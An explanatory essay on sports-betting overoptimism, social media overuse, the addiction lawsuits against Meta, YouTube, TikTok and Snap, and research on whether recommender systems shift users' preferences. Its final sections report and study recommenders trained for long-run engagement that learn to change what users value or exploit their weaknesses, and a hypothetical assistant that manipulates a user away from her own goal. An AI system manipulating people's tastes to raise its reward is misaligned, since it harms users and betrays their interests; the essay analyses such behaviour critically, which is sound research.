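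In *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025) ran a field experiment with frequent bettors to test the claim that betting is just entertainment. On average, participants predicted they would break even, but they lost 7.5 cents of every dollar they bet. They also showed signs of self-control problems, but overoptimism mattered more.

They may still have enjoyed betting, even though they were wrong about the price. Suppose someone bets $100 and gets $5 worth of fun from it. He expects to lose nothing, so he thinks he is $5 ahead, but on average he loses $7.50 and is $2.50 worse off. Another bettor who gets $10 worth of fun from the same bet is $2.50 better off on average. A betting company's records would show both as equally willing customers.

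A tax would discourage both of them. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are sports bettors overly optimistic?* (2024), the researchers estimated that the best tax for correcting these biases would be twice the prevailing rate. Because some bettors are much more biased than others, a measure that removed the bias itself could do better than a tax. However, *The rise of sports betting* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2026), a policy brief on the experiment with 444 high-volume bettors, concludes that the two industry-favoured remedies they tested, voluntary limits and reports of past losses, are largely ineffective.

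Another weakness of voluntary limits is that a limit on one app doesn't stop a person from betting on another. AIBM's *Sensible sports betting* (2026) notes that prediction markets and finance apps, which have fewer consumer protections, now offer sports bets, and that many Americans can place these bets in the same app that holds their retirement savings.

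## Social media: use that users say they do not want

Social media software picks posts for each user based on what that user has done before, whereas a slot machine offers everyone the same odds. Users don't pay for the service. The companies make money by selling advertisers access to users' attention, so they track satisfaction measures such as clicks, replies and time spent. By those measures, social media is very successful. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) cites estimates that over five billion people use it, for an average of more than two hours a day. Yet in the paper's survey of American adults, browsing social media was, along with diet, exercise and saving, among the things people most often said they did too much or too little of.

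### How a feed ranks posts

People post far more than any user could read, so the software has to rank the posts. It usually does this by predicting engagement, meaning actions such as liking a post, replying to it or watching a video to the end. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter, now called X, did this in April 2023. For each tweet, its algorithm estimated how likely the user was to respond in each of ten ways, including replying, retweeting it and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

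A simplified version with only two kinds of engagement might give each post

score = chance of a like + 5 × chance of a reply,

where the 5 means that the company values a reply five times as much as a like. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 2% chance of replying to it. The photograph scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. She has only a 5% chance of liking a stranger's insult to people who vote as she does, but a 20% chance of replying angrily, so the insult scores 0.05 + 1 = 1.05 and goes to the top of her feed. If she does reply, the software has one more example of her replying to insults, and it will predict a reply more confidently next time.

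A social media company can make a user angry without anyone there wanting to. Its method for choosing posts treats each action she takes as a sign that she wants more of the same, much as economists treat a purchase. This is often reasonable, since people mostly click on things they like. But an angry reply takes only seconds, and people may linger on a post without deciding to, so these actions are weaker evidence of what they want. The method also undervalues posts that please people without prompting them to act, such as a cousin's message that she got home safely.

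### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues measured how much engagement ranking differs from what users say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then judged both sets in random order, reporting what each tweet's author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

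The table gives some of the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings varied among the chronological tweets. The last column converts these differences into probabilities, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve.

| What participants rated | Engagement feed minus chronological feed | Chance that a random tweet from the engagement feed rates higher (50% means no difference) |
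| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | 63% |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 | 57% |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | 58% |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | 53% |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 | 52% |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 | 45% |

Engagement was some guide to what people wanted, since they slightly preferred the tweets it selected. But Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, and this added use brought hardly any more approval. On politics, people wanted the tweets the algorithm chose less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order.

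The researchers also sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated preferences. This feed contained less anger and made readers happier. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much as before toward the other side. A feed sorted by people's stated preferences may therefore suit them better but still narrow their view of politics.

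These answers had no consequences for the participants, and people may claim to want more edifying reading than they do. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because the algorithm also influences whom people follow.

The study doesn't establish that the ranking changed anyone's tastes. Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets the ranking selected, but that feeling may fade. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the ranking of people's Facebook and Instagram feeds had no significant effect on their hostility toward the other side over periods of up to three months.

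### Paying people to use their phones less

Experiments with money are more convincing than surveys because people have to give something up. In an earlier experiment, published in 2020, Allcott and other co-authors paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who deactivated it spent more time with family and friends, knew less about the news, and used Facebook less even after the experiment ended. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations.

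This continued drop in use suggests a habit, but it doesn't show whether people had been using Facebook more than they wanted to. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) designed an experiment to separate habit formation from self-control problems. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and used a phone app to record how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

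To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. While the payments lasted, the group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, or 39%. If the apps were not habit-forming, use should have returned to normal when the payments stopped, but the group still used them 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

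To measure self-control problems, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Wanting such a limit is a sign of a self-control problem, like a smoker's bet that she will quit. In this group, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although nobody was paid to set a limit. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

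The people offered a bonus knew about it three weeks in advance. If they had been looking ahead, they should have cut down early, as pregnant smokers did before a tax rise. They correctly predicted that using the apps less during the bonus period would make them use the apps less afterward, but they reduced their early use by only 12% of what the researchers' model would predict for people who fully took this into account. People can apparently understand a habit without considering it each time they pick up their phones.

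In the model, which combines the two effects, removing self-control problems would directly cut use by about 22 minutes a day. Because using the apps less also weakens the later desire to use them, the reduction would eventually grow to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of the time participants spent on these apps. That estimate relies on assumptions about how habits fade, and it assumes the limits eliminated self-control problems entirely. If the limits only reduced those problems, the true share would be larger.

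People varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

The researchers encouraged people to set limits that matched their ideal use, so a feature hidden in a settings menu would probably have had a smaller effect. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, before short videos spread across most of these apps, and it did not vary the apps' design. A person with little self-control might overuse a plain list of friends' messages too, so the 48 minutes cannot all be attributed to the companies' design choices.

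Researchers would have to compare features to find out what the design adds. Allcott and colleagues suggest distinguishing addictive features, which people would choose in advance to do without, from merely engaging ones. Suppose a company introduces autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and viewing rises by ten minutes a day. Either kind of feature could produce that rise. To tell which kind autoplay is, the company could let people choose on Sunday whether to have it for the following week. If most keep it, they probably value the extra viewing. If most switch it off, yet watch longer whenever it is on, the feature is addictive in this sense.

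### Whether the word "addiction" fits

Scientists disagree about whether social media can be addictive. The DSM-5, the manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, lists gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Allcott and colleagues use an economic definition of addiction, which combines habit formation with self-control problems. A person can meet this definition by watching videos for half an hour longer than she planned, without any of the damage to work, health or family that a doctor would look for.

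The evidence of harm to mental health is also weaker than the evidence of overuse. In the experiment, the bonus raised a general measure of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. People mostly reported better concentration and less distraction, and neither treatment had a statistically significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety. Experiments in which people deactivated their accounts have found small improvements. But these trials lasted only weeks, and the participants were adults. Younger users may form habits more easily, but they may also benefit more from contact with friends. Comparing heavy and light users does not show whether social media causes harm, because unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones more.

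Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each user about $4.62 over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across 254 million Americans. They also cite estimates that users gain from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year from a single platform. By these estimates, people overuse social media but are still much better off with it than without it, which is perhaps the companies' best economic defence.

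### Paying for everyone to leave

The large estimates of what social media is worth to users come from asking people how much money they would want to give up a platform. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) uses such answers to value four platforms, and cites an earlier estimate that Facebook was worth $31 billion a month to its American users. But the same study finds that a platform's value to a user depends substantially on her connections there. Her friends would stay on the platform if she left, so part of what she asks for is compensation for being cut off from them.

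In an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured how users valued TikTok and Instagram (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*). Students could gain or lose real money by their answers, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Almost all users would pay for access while others kept using the platforms, according to a summary published by the research institute Brookings (2026). But users were also willing, on average, to pay to have a platform deactivated for four weeks across their whole campus, themselves included. In a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a product market trap, meaning that many people feel pressed to use something because others do, although they would prefer it not to exist.

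An example shows how both answers can make sense. Suppose a student assigns a value of $0 to four weeks in which nobody on campus uses TikTok, and compares every other situation with that.

| | Other students use TikTok | Nobody uses TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She uses it | −$10 | – |
| She does not use it | −$40 | $0 |

Compared with a campus without TikTok, a student might be $10 worse off if she and her classmates all use it, because of the hours it takes up, and $40 worse off if only she stays away, because she misses jokes and invitations. She would want $30 to quit alone, but would pay up to $10 to have everyone quit. If 1,000 students are like her, the usual method of adding up what each would want to quit alone values the platform at $30,000, even though it leaves them $10,000 worse off in total. TikTok's records would show 1,000 active users.

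The student can end up in this trap without a self-control problem or any change in her tastes. Both she and a smoker lose something by stopping, but her loss comes mostly from other people's use rather than her own past use. Galbraith's emulation works similarly, since each person's purchase makes the neighbours want the same thing. Self-control problems can make the trap worse, because a student who scrolls for longer than she meant to gives her friends more reason to use the platform.

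*I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a newsletter article on the research, reports that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off because of the platforms, so about half of Instagram's users were not. College students also live unusually close together and may feel left out more easily than a 50-year-old who uses Instagram to follow potters. Four weeks is also a short time. The students had to imagine a campus without TikTok, and they may have pictured evenings with friends when everybody would have moved to another app.

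Parents have tried a solution to the same problem. The Wait Until 8th campaign asks them to pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same school year have signed, so a family that signs doesn't risk having the only child in the class without a phone. More than 145,000 families have joined, according to Allcott and colleagues.

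### Why a platform might make itself worse

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2023) models a case in which competition for attention leads companies to offer a worse service. Each platform chooses how addictive to be. Making a platform more addictive lowers the value of joining it, but raises the value of each additional hour for someone who has joined. Culverhouse's *How Does Competition Interact with Addictive Social Media Platforms and Their Users?*, an account by the business school where Kim works, gives intrusive notifications and feeds full of low-quality posts as examples of tactics that hold attention at the expense of quality.

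Suppose a user has four hours a day for social media, and platforms earn money for each hour she spends there. Belonging to an ordinary platform is worth 10 to her, because she can exchange messages with friends in almost no time, and each hour of browsing adds 2. Belonging to an addictive platform is worth only 2, because her friends' messages get lost among notifications, but each hour adds 3.

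| Platforms available | Her hours on each | Total value to her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One ordinary | 4 | 10 + 4 × 2 = 18 |
| Two ordinary | 2 and 2 | 10 + 10 + 4 × 2 = 28 |
| One ordinary, one addictive | 0 and 4 | 10 + 2 + 4 × 3 = 24 |
| Two addictive | 2 and 2 | 2 + 2 + 4 × 3 = 16 |

A platform without a rival gets all four of the user's hours whether or not it is addictive, so it gains nothing by becoming addictive. With two non-addictive platforms, either can go from two hours to four by becoming addictive, and the other must then do the same to win any hours back. They end up with two hours each, as before, and the user is worse off than she was with a single non-addictive platform. Competition, which Hayek expected to protect consumers, causes this harm even though the user always spends her time where it is worth most to her.

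In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competition can make platforms worse when attention is scarce, because platforms can then grow mainly by taking time from one another. A platform that needs to attract new users has more reason to care about quality. The model does not show that competition has made real platforms worse.

They also find that restricting use can help. If a rule limited the user to two hours a day on each platform, an ordinary platform that already had two hours could not gain more time by becoming addictive. The rule would have to cover both platforms, because if it covered only one, the other could still become addictive and take all four hours.

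### The lawsuits against Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap

American courts have begun to consider whether the companies are responsible for how they design their apps. The Los Angeles Times' *Is social media harmful for kids?* (2026) explains that a federal law, Section 230, shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. Lawyers for young people who say they became addicted have therefore focused on the apps' design. The features they blame include autoplay and infinite scroll, a feed that never ends.

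The first case to reach trial concerned a Californian woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said she became addicted to social media while in elementary school. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million. In June, the court refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies have said they will appeal (Morris, *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*).

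The verdict is weaker evidence about design than Judge Kessler's findings on cigarettes. Kessler detailed what the tobacco companies knew and did over decades, whereas this jury decided whether two companies were responsible for harm to one person. The jury did not have to estimate how much less she would have used the apps without a particular feature. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people. Meta says it has been building safety tools for more than a decade, and Snap argues that its product is mainly for messaging and differs from Instagram.

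In July, a Florida teenager whose case was next due for trial dropped his claims against Meta after the other defendants had settled (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). On 26 August, Meta settled with nearly every American state and territory over claims that its platforms harmed teenagers. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put that settlement at $17.1 billion, while *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts it at more than $18 billion.

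*Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) gives "up to $18 billion" because Meta will pay about $5 billion of that only if the states reach similar settlements with its rivals. Otherwise, the total would be about $12 billion or $13 billion. The conditional $5 billion is too large to explain the gap between $17.1 billion and $18 billion, but the two counts may include different states and payments. Florida, for instance, rejected the deal as too small. Meta will spread the payments over ten years, so even the full $18 billion comes to $1.8 billion a year.

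The changes to the product may matter more than the money. Meta agreed to limit American teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and to restrict their use at night, according to Playtech.ro's *Mark Zuckerberg, dat în judecată de un acționar Meta* (2026). The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) reports that part of the deal depended on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, such as limiting daily screen time. Ichihashi and Kim's model suggests why Meta would want that condition, since teenagers who reach its limit could move to a rival's app. But a time limit doesn't change how posts are ranked, so Meta could still fill the two hours with whatever gets the most replies. The limit also applies both to teenagers who overuse the apps and to those who don't.

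A second trial, over claims by two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., was due to open in Los Angeles on 4 November. TikTok and YouTube settled beforehand. Meta settled with the second of the two on 30 October, and Snap settled on 2 November, which ended the case before opening statements. People close to Meta told the news agency AFP that the company had settled for business reasons. A settlement is not an admission that an app is addictive. It also meant that the heads of Meta, Instagram and Snap did not have to testify.

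The lawsuits may still restrain the companies without a trial. Morris, citing a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, says that Meta paid two teenagers a total of $7 million and that about 9,800 cases are pending against the four companies, some 2,000 of them from school districts. If the other 7,800 cases each cost $3.5 million, the average of those two payments, the total would be around $27 billion. It is likely to be much lower, because many claims will fail or settle for less. But the prospect of such payments gives a company a reason to care whether a feature harms its users, which it would not have if it considered only how long they spend on the app.

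On 13 November, injured users and school districts asked a federal judge to penalise Meta for allegedly withholding tens of thousands of documents (Clough, 2026, *Meta's 'Privilege Abuse' Warrants Sanctions, MDL Judge Told*). Four days later, a shareholder sued Meta's leaders, alleging that they had put profits ahead of children's safety and deliberately designed the platforms to addict teenagers (Berg, 2026, *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal*). No court has yet ruled on the shareholder's allegations.

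## Recommender systems: when changing the user is the best policy

Ranking posts by predicted replies takes users' tastes as given. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can also get them by changing the user. In a passage quoted in a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, he wrote that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show users things they like to click on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He repeated the argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures, according to the New Statesman (2021).

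Machine-learning researchers use the term preference shift for a change in taste caused by a system's own actions. Russell argues that such shifts can be profitable even if nobody intends them.

### Why a predictable user is worth more

Suppose one reader clicks on 30% of left-wing articles and 30% of right-wing ones, while another clicks on 60% of left-wing articles and no right-wing ones. If an algorithm shows them an equal number of each, both readers click 30% of the time. It can raise the second reader's rate to 60% by showing only left-wing articles, but the first reader will click 30% of the time whatever the mix.

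Suppose that 100 unusually partisan articles would turn the first reader into the second, and that she clicks on only 10 of them. The algorithm loses 20 clicks while it changes her, then gains 30 on every 100 articles after that. Over 1,000 articles, leaving her alone yields 300 clicks and changing her yields 10 + 540 = 550. The initial loss of clicks corresponds to the money the supplier spent on persuasion in the two-goods example.

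A recommender can learn to change its users without any engineer thinking of it. YouTube, Meta and other companies have worked on training recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training strengthens those that lead to more reward. If partisan articles lead to more clicks later, training will strengthen the tendency to recommend them, whether readers click because the articles are good or because the articles have changed them.

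The argument requires that recommendations change what users value and that this change raise the reward the system gets in training. In the example, a system that gets credit only for the next click loses reward by showing the partisan articles, because the later gains don't count. With a longer horizon, training counts rewards further into the future, so the system gets credit for those gains.

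The forum poster accepted this logic but doubted that it described existing algorithms. Changing people is difficult, so random variation in clicks might hide any gain from it, and an algorithm can gain more easily by serving their existing tastes. The poster also noted that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel may lead to many more views without changing what that person values.

The objection about random variation is weaker for a large platform. Suppose changing users' tastes would raise the share of recommendations they click on from 30% to 30.1%. A company comparing two versions of its algorithm could reliably detect that difference with about 3.3 million recommendations from each, or somewhat more because one person's clicks tend to be alike. A platform with hundreds of millions of users makes far more recommendations than that every day. A better reason for doubt is that there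 are easier ways to increase clicks, although a company that has already made most of the easier gains may have mainly harder ones left.

### A simulation of users whose tastes can change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) tested the argument with simulated users, so they knew exactly what each user valued at every step.

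The model represents a user's tastes as an arrow, u, and each item as another arrow, x. An item's value to the user is u · x, which is largest when the arrows point the same way. If both arrows have length 1, the value is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for an item at right angles and −1 for an opposite one. In the experiment, the arrows pointed to places on a circle, so a single angle described a user's tastes.

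At each step, the recommender offers a list and the user picks one item. The chance of picking a particular kind of item is proportional to

its share of the list × e^(β × its value to the user),

where β measures how reliably the user picks what suits them. The researchers made β depend on the user's tastes. It had a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. Suppose half of a list matches the user perfectly and the other half is worth 0 to them. A user at 80° picks a matching item 73% of the time, and a user at 270° does so 98% of the time. The recommender therefore gets more engagement from the second user with an equally good list. Carroll and colleagues suggest two other reasons why some tastes might be easier to satisfy. More content may exist for them, or strong tastes may lead to more engagement than mild ones.

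The simulated users changed their tastes to suit what they expected to see, while giving some weight to the tastes they already had. Similarly, someone in a town full of noodle shops might come to like noodles. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences.

All the users started with tastes near 130°. A recommender trained for long-run engagement moved their tastes far from there and concentrated them at one spot on the circle. A recommender trained only for immediate engagement had a similar but much weaker effect. When the recommendations were random, users' tastes stayed more spread out and drifted toward the other easy spot.

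To judge these changes, the researchers defined "safe" shifts as ones they had some reason to trust. They used two rough versions, in which users either kept their initial tastes or developed tastes as they would under random recommendations. They then totaled the value of the items users picked, according to each set of tastes. They also trained a long-horizon recommender with a penalty, so that it was rewarded for all three totals in the table, not just for engagement.

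| Total value of the items picked, judged by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The distance from a safe shift is the engagement total minus the total as judged by the safe tastes. When users' initial tastes are treated as the safe ones, the distance is 7.57 for the long-horizon recommender and 3.72 for the short-horizon one. The long-horizon recommender scored highest when judged by the tastes users ended up with, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes.

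On the sum of the three totals, the long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than the short-horizon one, which scored 40% worse than the one with the penalty. The sum includes engagement, so these percentages do not measure unwanted taste change alone. The recommender with the penalty was also rewarded in training for the same three totals, so it is unsurprising that it scored best.

Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement from the penalty slight, but engagement falls by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. A company whose advertising income rose and fell with engagement would probably disagree, though it would lose only about 8% if it already used the short-horizon recommender.

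A real company can't look up its users' tastes, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from the lists users saw and the items they picked. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, but its scores were too high. For one long-horizon recommender without a penalty, it estimated a total score of 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A company that relied on such a model might correctly identify the worse of two algorithms but underestimate how bad it was.

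The simulation was designed to meet both of the argument's conditions, that users adapt to what they see and that some tastes are more profitable than others. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which the long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive. Their result shows that training can find this strategy where it exists, but does not show that it exists on a real platform.

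### More viewing with the same tastes

An algorithm may also raise engagement by exploiting people's weaknesses, without changing what they value. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000. Each video has five features that people can enjoy and five tricks, such as cliffhangers, that keep them watching. The better the video fits a user's tastes and weaknesses, the more likely the user is to finish it.

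A recommender that knew both got users to finish about 77% of its videos, while one that always picked the video they would enjoy most got them to finish about 46%. After subtracting what users could have gained from doing something else, the first left them 2.4 points worse off per video and the second left them 3 points better off. Users' tastes never changed, so a rise in viewing after a company changes its algorithm is, on its own, poor evidence that tastes have shifted.

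Users can also influence the algorithm by refusing what it recommends. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) analyses a user who decides sensibly whether to start something but has less control over how long she continues. She might want calm music while she works, although a favourite singer would keep her listening longer. If she would listen to the singer for 40 minutes and to calm music for 20, she has to refuse the singer more than half the time before calm music becomes the better choice for the algorithm.

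A user who refuses a recommendation gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. In Shirali's model, users who don't look that far ahead end up serving the algorithm's objective. A button that takes a little effort to press, and so shows real lack of interest, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look.

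### Which tastes to use as a baseline

A company that wants to avoid unwanted taste changes must first decide which changes are unwanted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a model in which an AI system's actions can change how a person evaluates its later actions. In one example, a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. The first video is worth −100 to him, but it changes him, so each later video is worth 100. The total is −100 after one video, 0 after two and 100 after three. If doing nothing is worth 0, a system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him when it plans over more than two steps.

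Before the change, Bob wants the system never to show him such videos, even if he later becomes a believer, but afterward he wants it always to show them. No policy is best by both his earlier and his later preferences. We can't tell from the numbers alone which preferences to use, because the same numbers could also describe a change that most people would welcome, as with the customer who learned to love novels.

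A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it can create other problems, such as clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later. A system rewarded only for immediate clicks has an incentive to use such headlines, while one with a longer horizon would also count the loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding this kind of clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

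One advantage of using initial tastes as the baseline is that everyone has them before the system does anything. But this baseline can keep people as they are when they would be better off changing. A therapy chatbot that judges every session by what a patient wanted at the start may keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that he would otherwise have come to question. Serving someone's initial tastes can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate being one. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one.

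One baseline for judging a recommender's influence is how a person's tastes would change under random recommendations, since people change anyway. The 2022 study used this baseline to approximate how tastes would develop if a person could consider everything available, without a recommender narrowing the choice. But a random feed influences people too, and few people would otherwise spend their evenings watching random videos. They would be with friends or reading a newspaper, which would also influence their tastes. Under this baseline, any further improvement would also count as suspect, which makes little sense for a program meant to teach someone to enjoy mathematics.

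A third possibility is to ask whether people endorse the change. But if they answer afterward, the system may already have shaped their answer. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it nags her, and she ends up happily eating fast food. She endorses the result, but it would have horrified her at the start.

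The researchers compared eight possible standards, and each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious. The most cautious standard allows a policy only if every version of the person the system could produce would be at least as satisfied with that policy as with inaction, so in Bob's case it allows only inaction.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limiting the size and speed of the influence instead. At each step, they would measure the distance between a person's expected tastes under the system and under a reference policy. They would limit both the distance at any single step and the sum of the distances over all steps. For example, on a scale from 0 to 100, the limits might be 2 points in any week and 20 in total. A 2-point shift in the first week would count again every week it lasted, so it would reach the total limit in ten weeks even if it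 never grew.

The proposal would slow down a system like the one in the simulation, but it has a gap because it compares expected tastes, which are averages. If a system were equally likely to push someone 30 points to the left or 30 points to the right, their expected position would not move, so the system would pass. A limit on how far each possible outcome strays would close this gap.

Kanwal and Tran also leave open what the reference policy should be. They suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, and acknowledge that a baseline without intervention works badly for someone whose existing tastes reflect an addiction. Their paper contains no experiment, so it is not yet clear whether a company could measure people's tastes well enough to apply the limits.

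### What YouTube recommends

Simulations have also produced political radicalisation. In *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023), simulated users choosing from 40,000 real news articles soon saw more extreme content and became more radical. Results from studies of real platforms are less consistent.

Much of the research consists of audits, in which researchers record what an algorithm recommends. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes one that found YouTube recommended more videos that agreed with users' views, particularly to right-leaning users. But it also describes Ledwich and Zaitsev's study of 800 political channels, which found that the algorithm favoured mainstream and politically neutral videos. Another audit found that the recommendations gradually replaced sad videos with happier ones.

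Auditors often use bots, automated accounts that imitate users. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 of them, and *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* also used bots and found a Republican skew. Bots let researchers control each account's viewing history, but a bot has no tastes to change. *Systematic review*, which covers research on YouTube and problematic content, found that most studies did not account for personalisation, and only two of the most recent followed real users.

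In studies of real users, it is hard to separate the algorithm's influence from users' existing tastes. Ribeiro and colleagues examined the comments of almost six million YouTube users and found that people who commented on moderately fringe channels were more likely than others to comment on far-right channels later. Recommendations may have caused this shift, or the users may already have been moving toward those channels. Other researchers found that many views of political videos came from links on other websites, and that viewers of extreme channels tended to be subscribers.

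### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

Experiments can separate the two influences by assigning recommendations at random. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people in the United States, run on a site built to resemble YouTube. In the first three, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the others only two did.

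The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. If people had picked at random, the slant would have moved their choices by about 12 points.

Opinions barely moved. On a scale from 0 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative, most differences were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. They did detect larger effects of the first video on moderates, so the videos could change people's minds, but slanting the recommendations afterward made little difference.

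In the fourth experiment, some participants watched a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos. Liu and colleagues report no substantial polarising effect there either. They also found that YouTube's actual recommendations led from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones.

Changing users is a recommender's best policy only if it increases the reward, and slanted recommendations had mixed effects on viewing time. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner when the recommendations were slanted. Both effects were large, since the average visit lasted 23 minutes. A recommender rewarded for viewing time might therefore gain by slanting recommendations for the first group but lose by doing so for the second.

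These results are good evidence against the claim that a short session of slanted recommendations radicalises most viewers. They are less informative about years of use. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving a single step on every five-point question. That is modest for one session, but it could become large if it accumulated and would hardly matter if it soon faded. The researchers measured opinions right after the session, so they could not tell which would happen. They also caution that small groups of vulnerable people may respond more strongly, and that YouTube's algorithm may have been more radicalising before the company changed it in 2019.

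Experiments on Facebook and Instagram have lasted longer. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that substantially reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. It did not find that such sources polarise people. The experiment with re-ranked feeds, which followed people for up to three months, had a similar result. But Milli and colleagues note that it could not measure how ranking affects the people who write posts. If a platform rewards insults, its users may write more of them, and people whose feeds the researchers changed would see those insults too.

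### What these experiments leave unmeasured

A viewer can develop a taste for angry political videos without changing her opinion on the minimum wage, and a platform paid for viewing time profits from that taste. Liu and colleagues recorded which videos people chose, but only while the two groups were getting different recommendations, so the choices partly reflected what was on offer. To measure a change of taste, they would have had to give both groups the same recommendations afterward and see whether their choices still differed.

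The researchers also set a fixed rule for the slanted recommendations. Russell's argument is about a system whose training searches for whatever raises engagement later. That search might find something more effective than three like-minded videos out of four, or it might find nothing that works. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders shift people's preferences in undesirable ways in practice, and these later experiments on opinion do not measure this.

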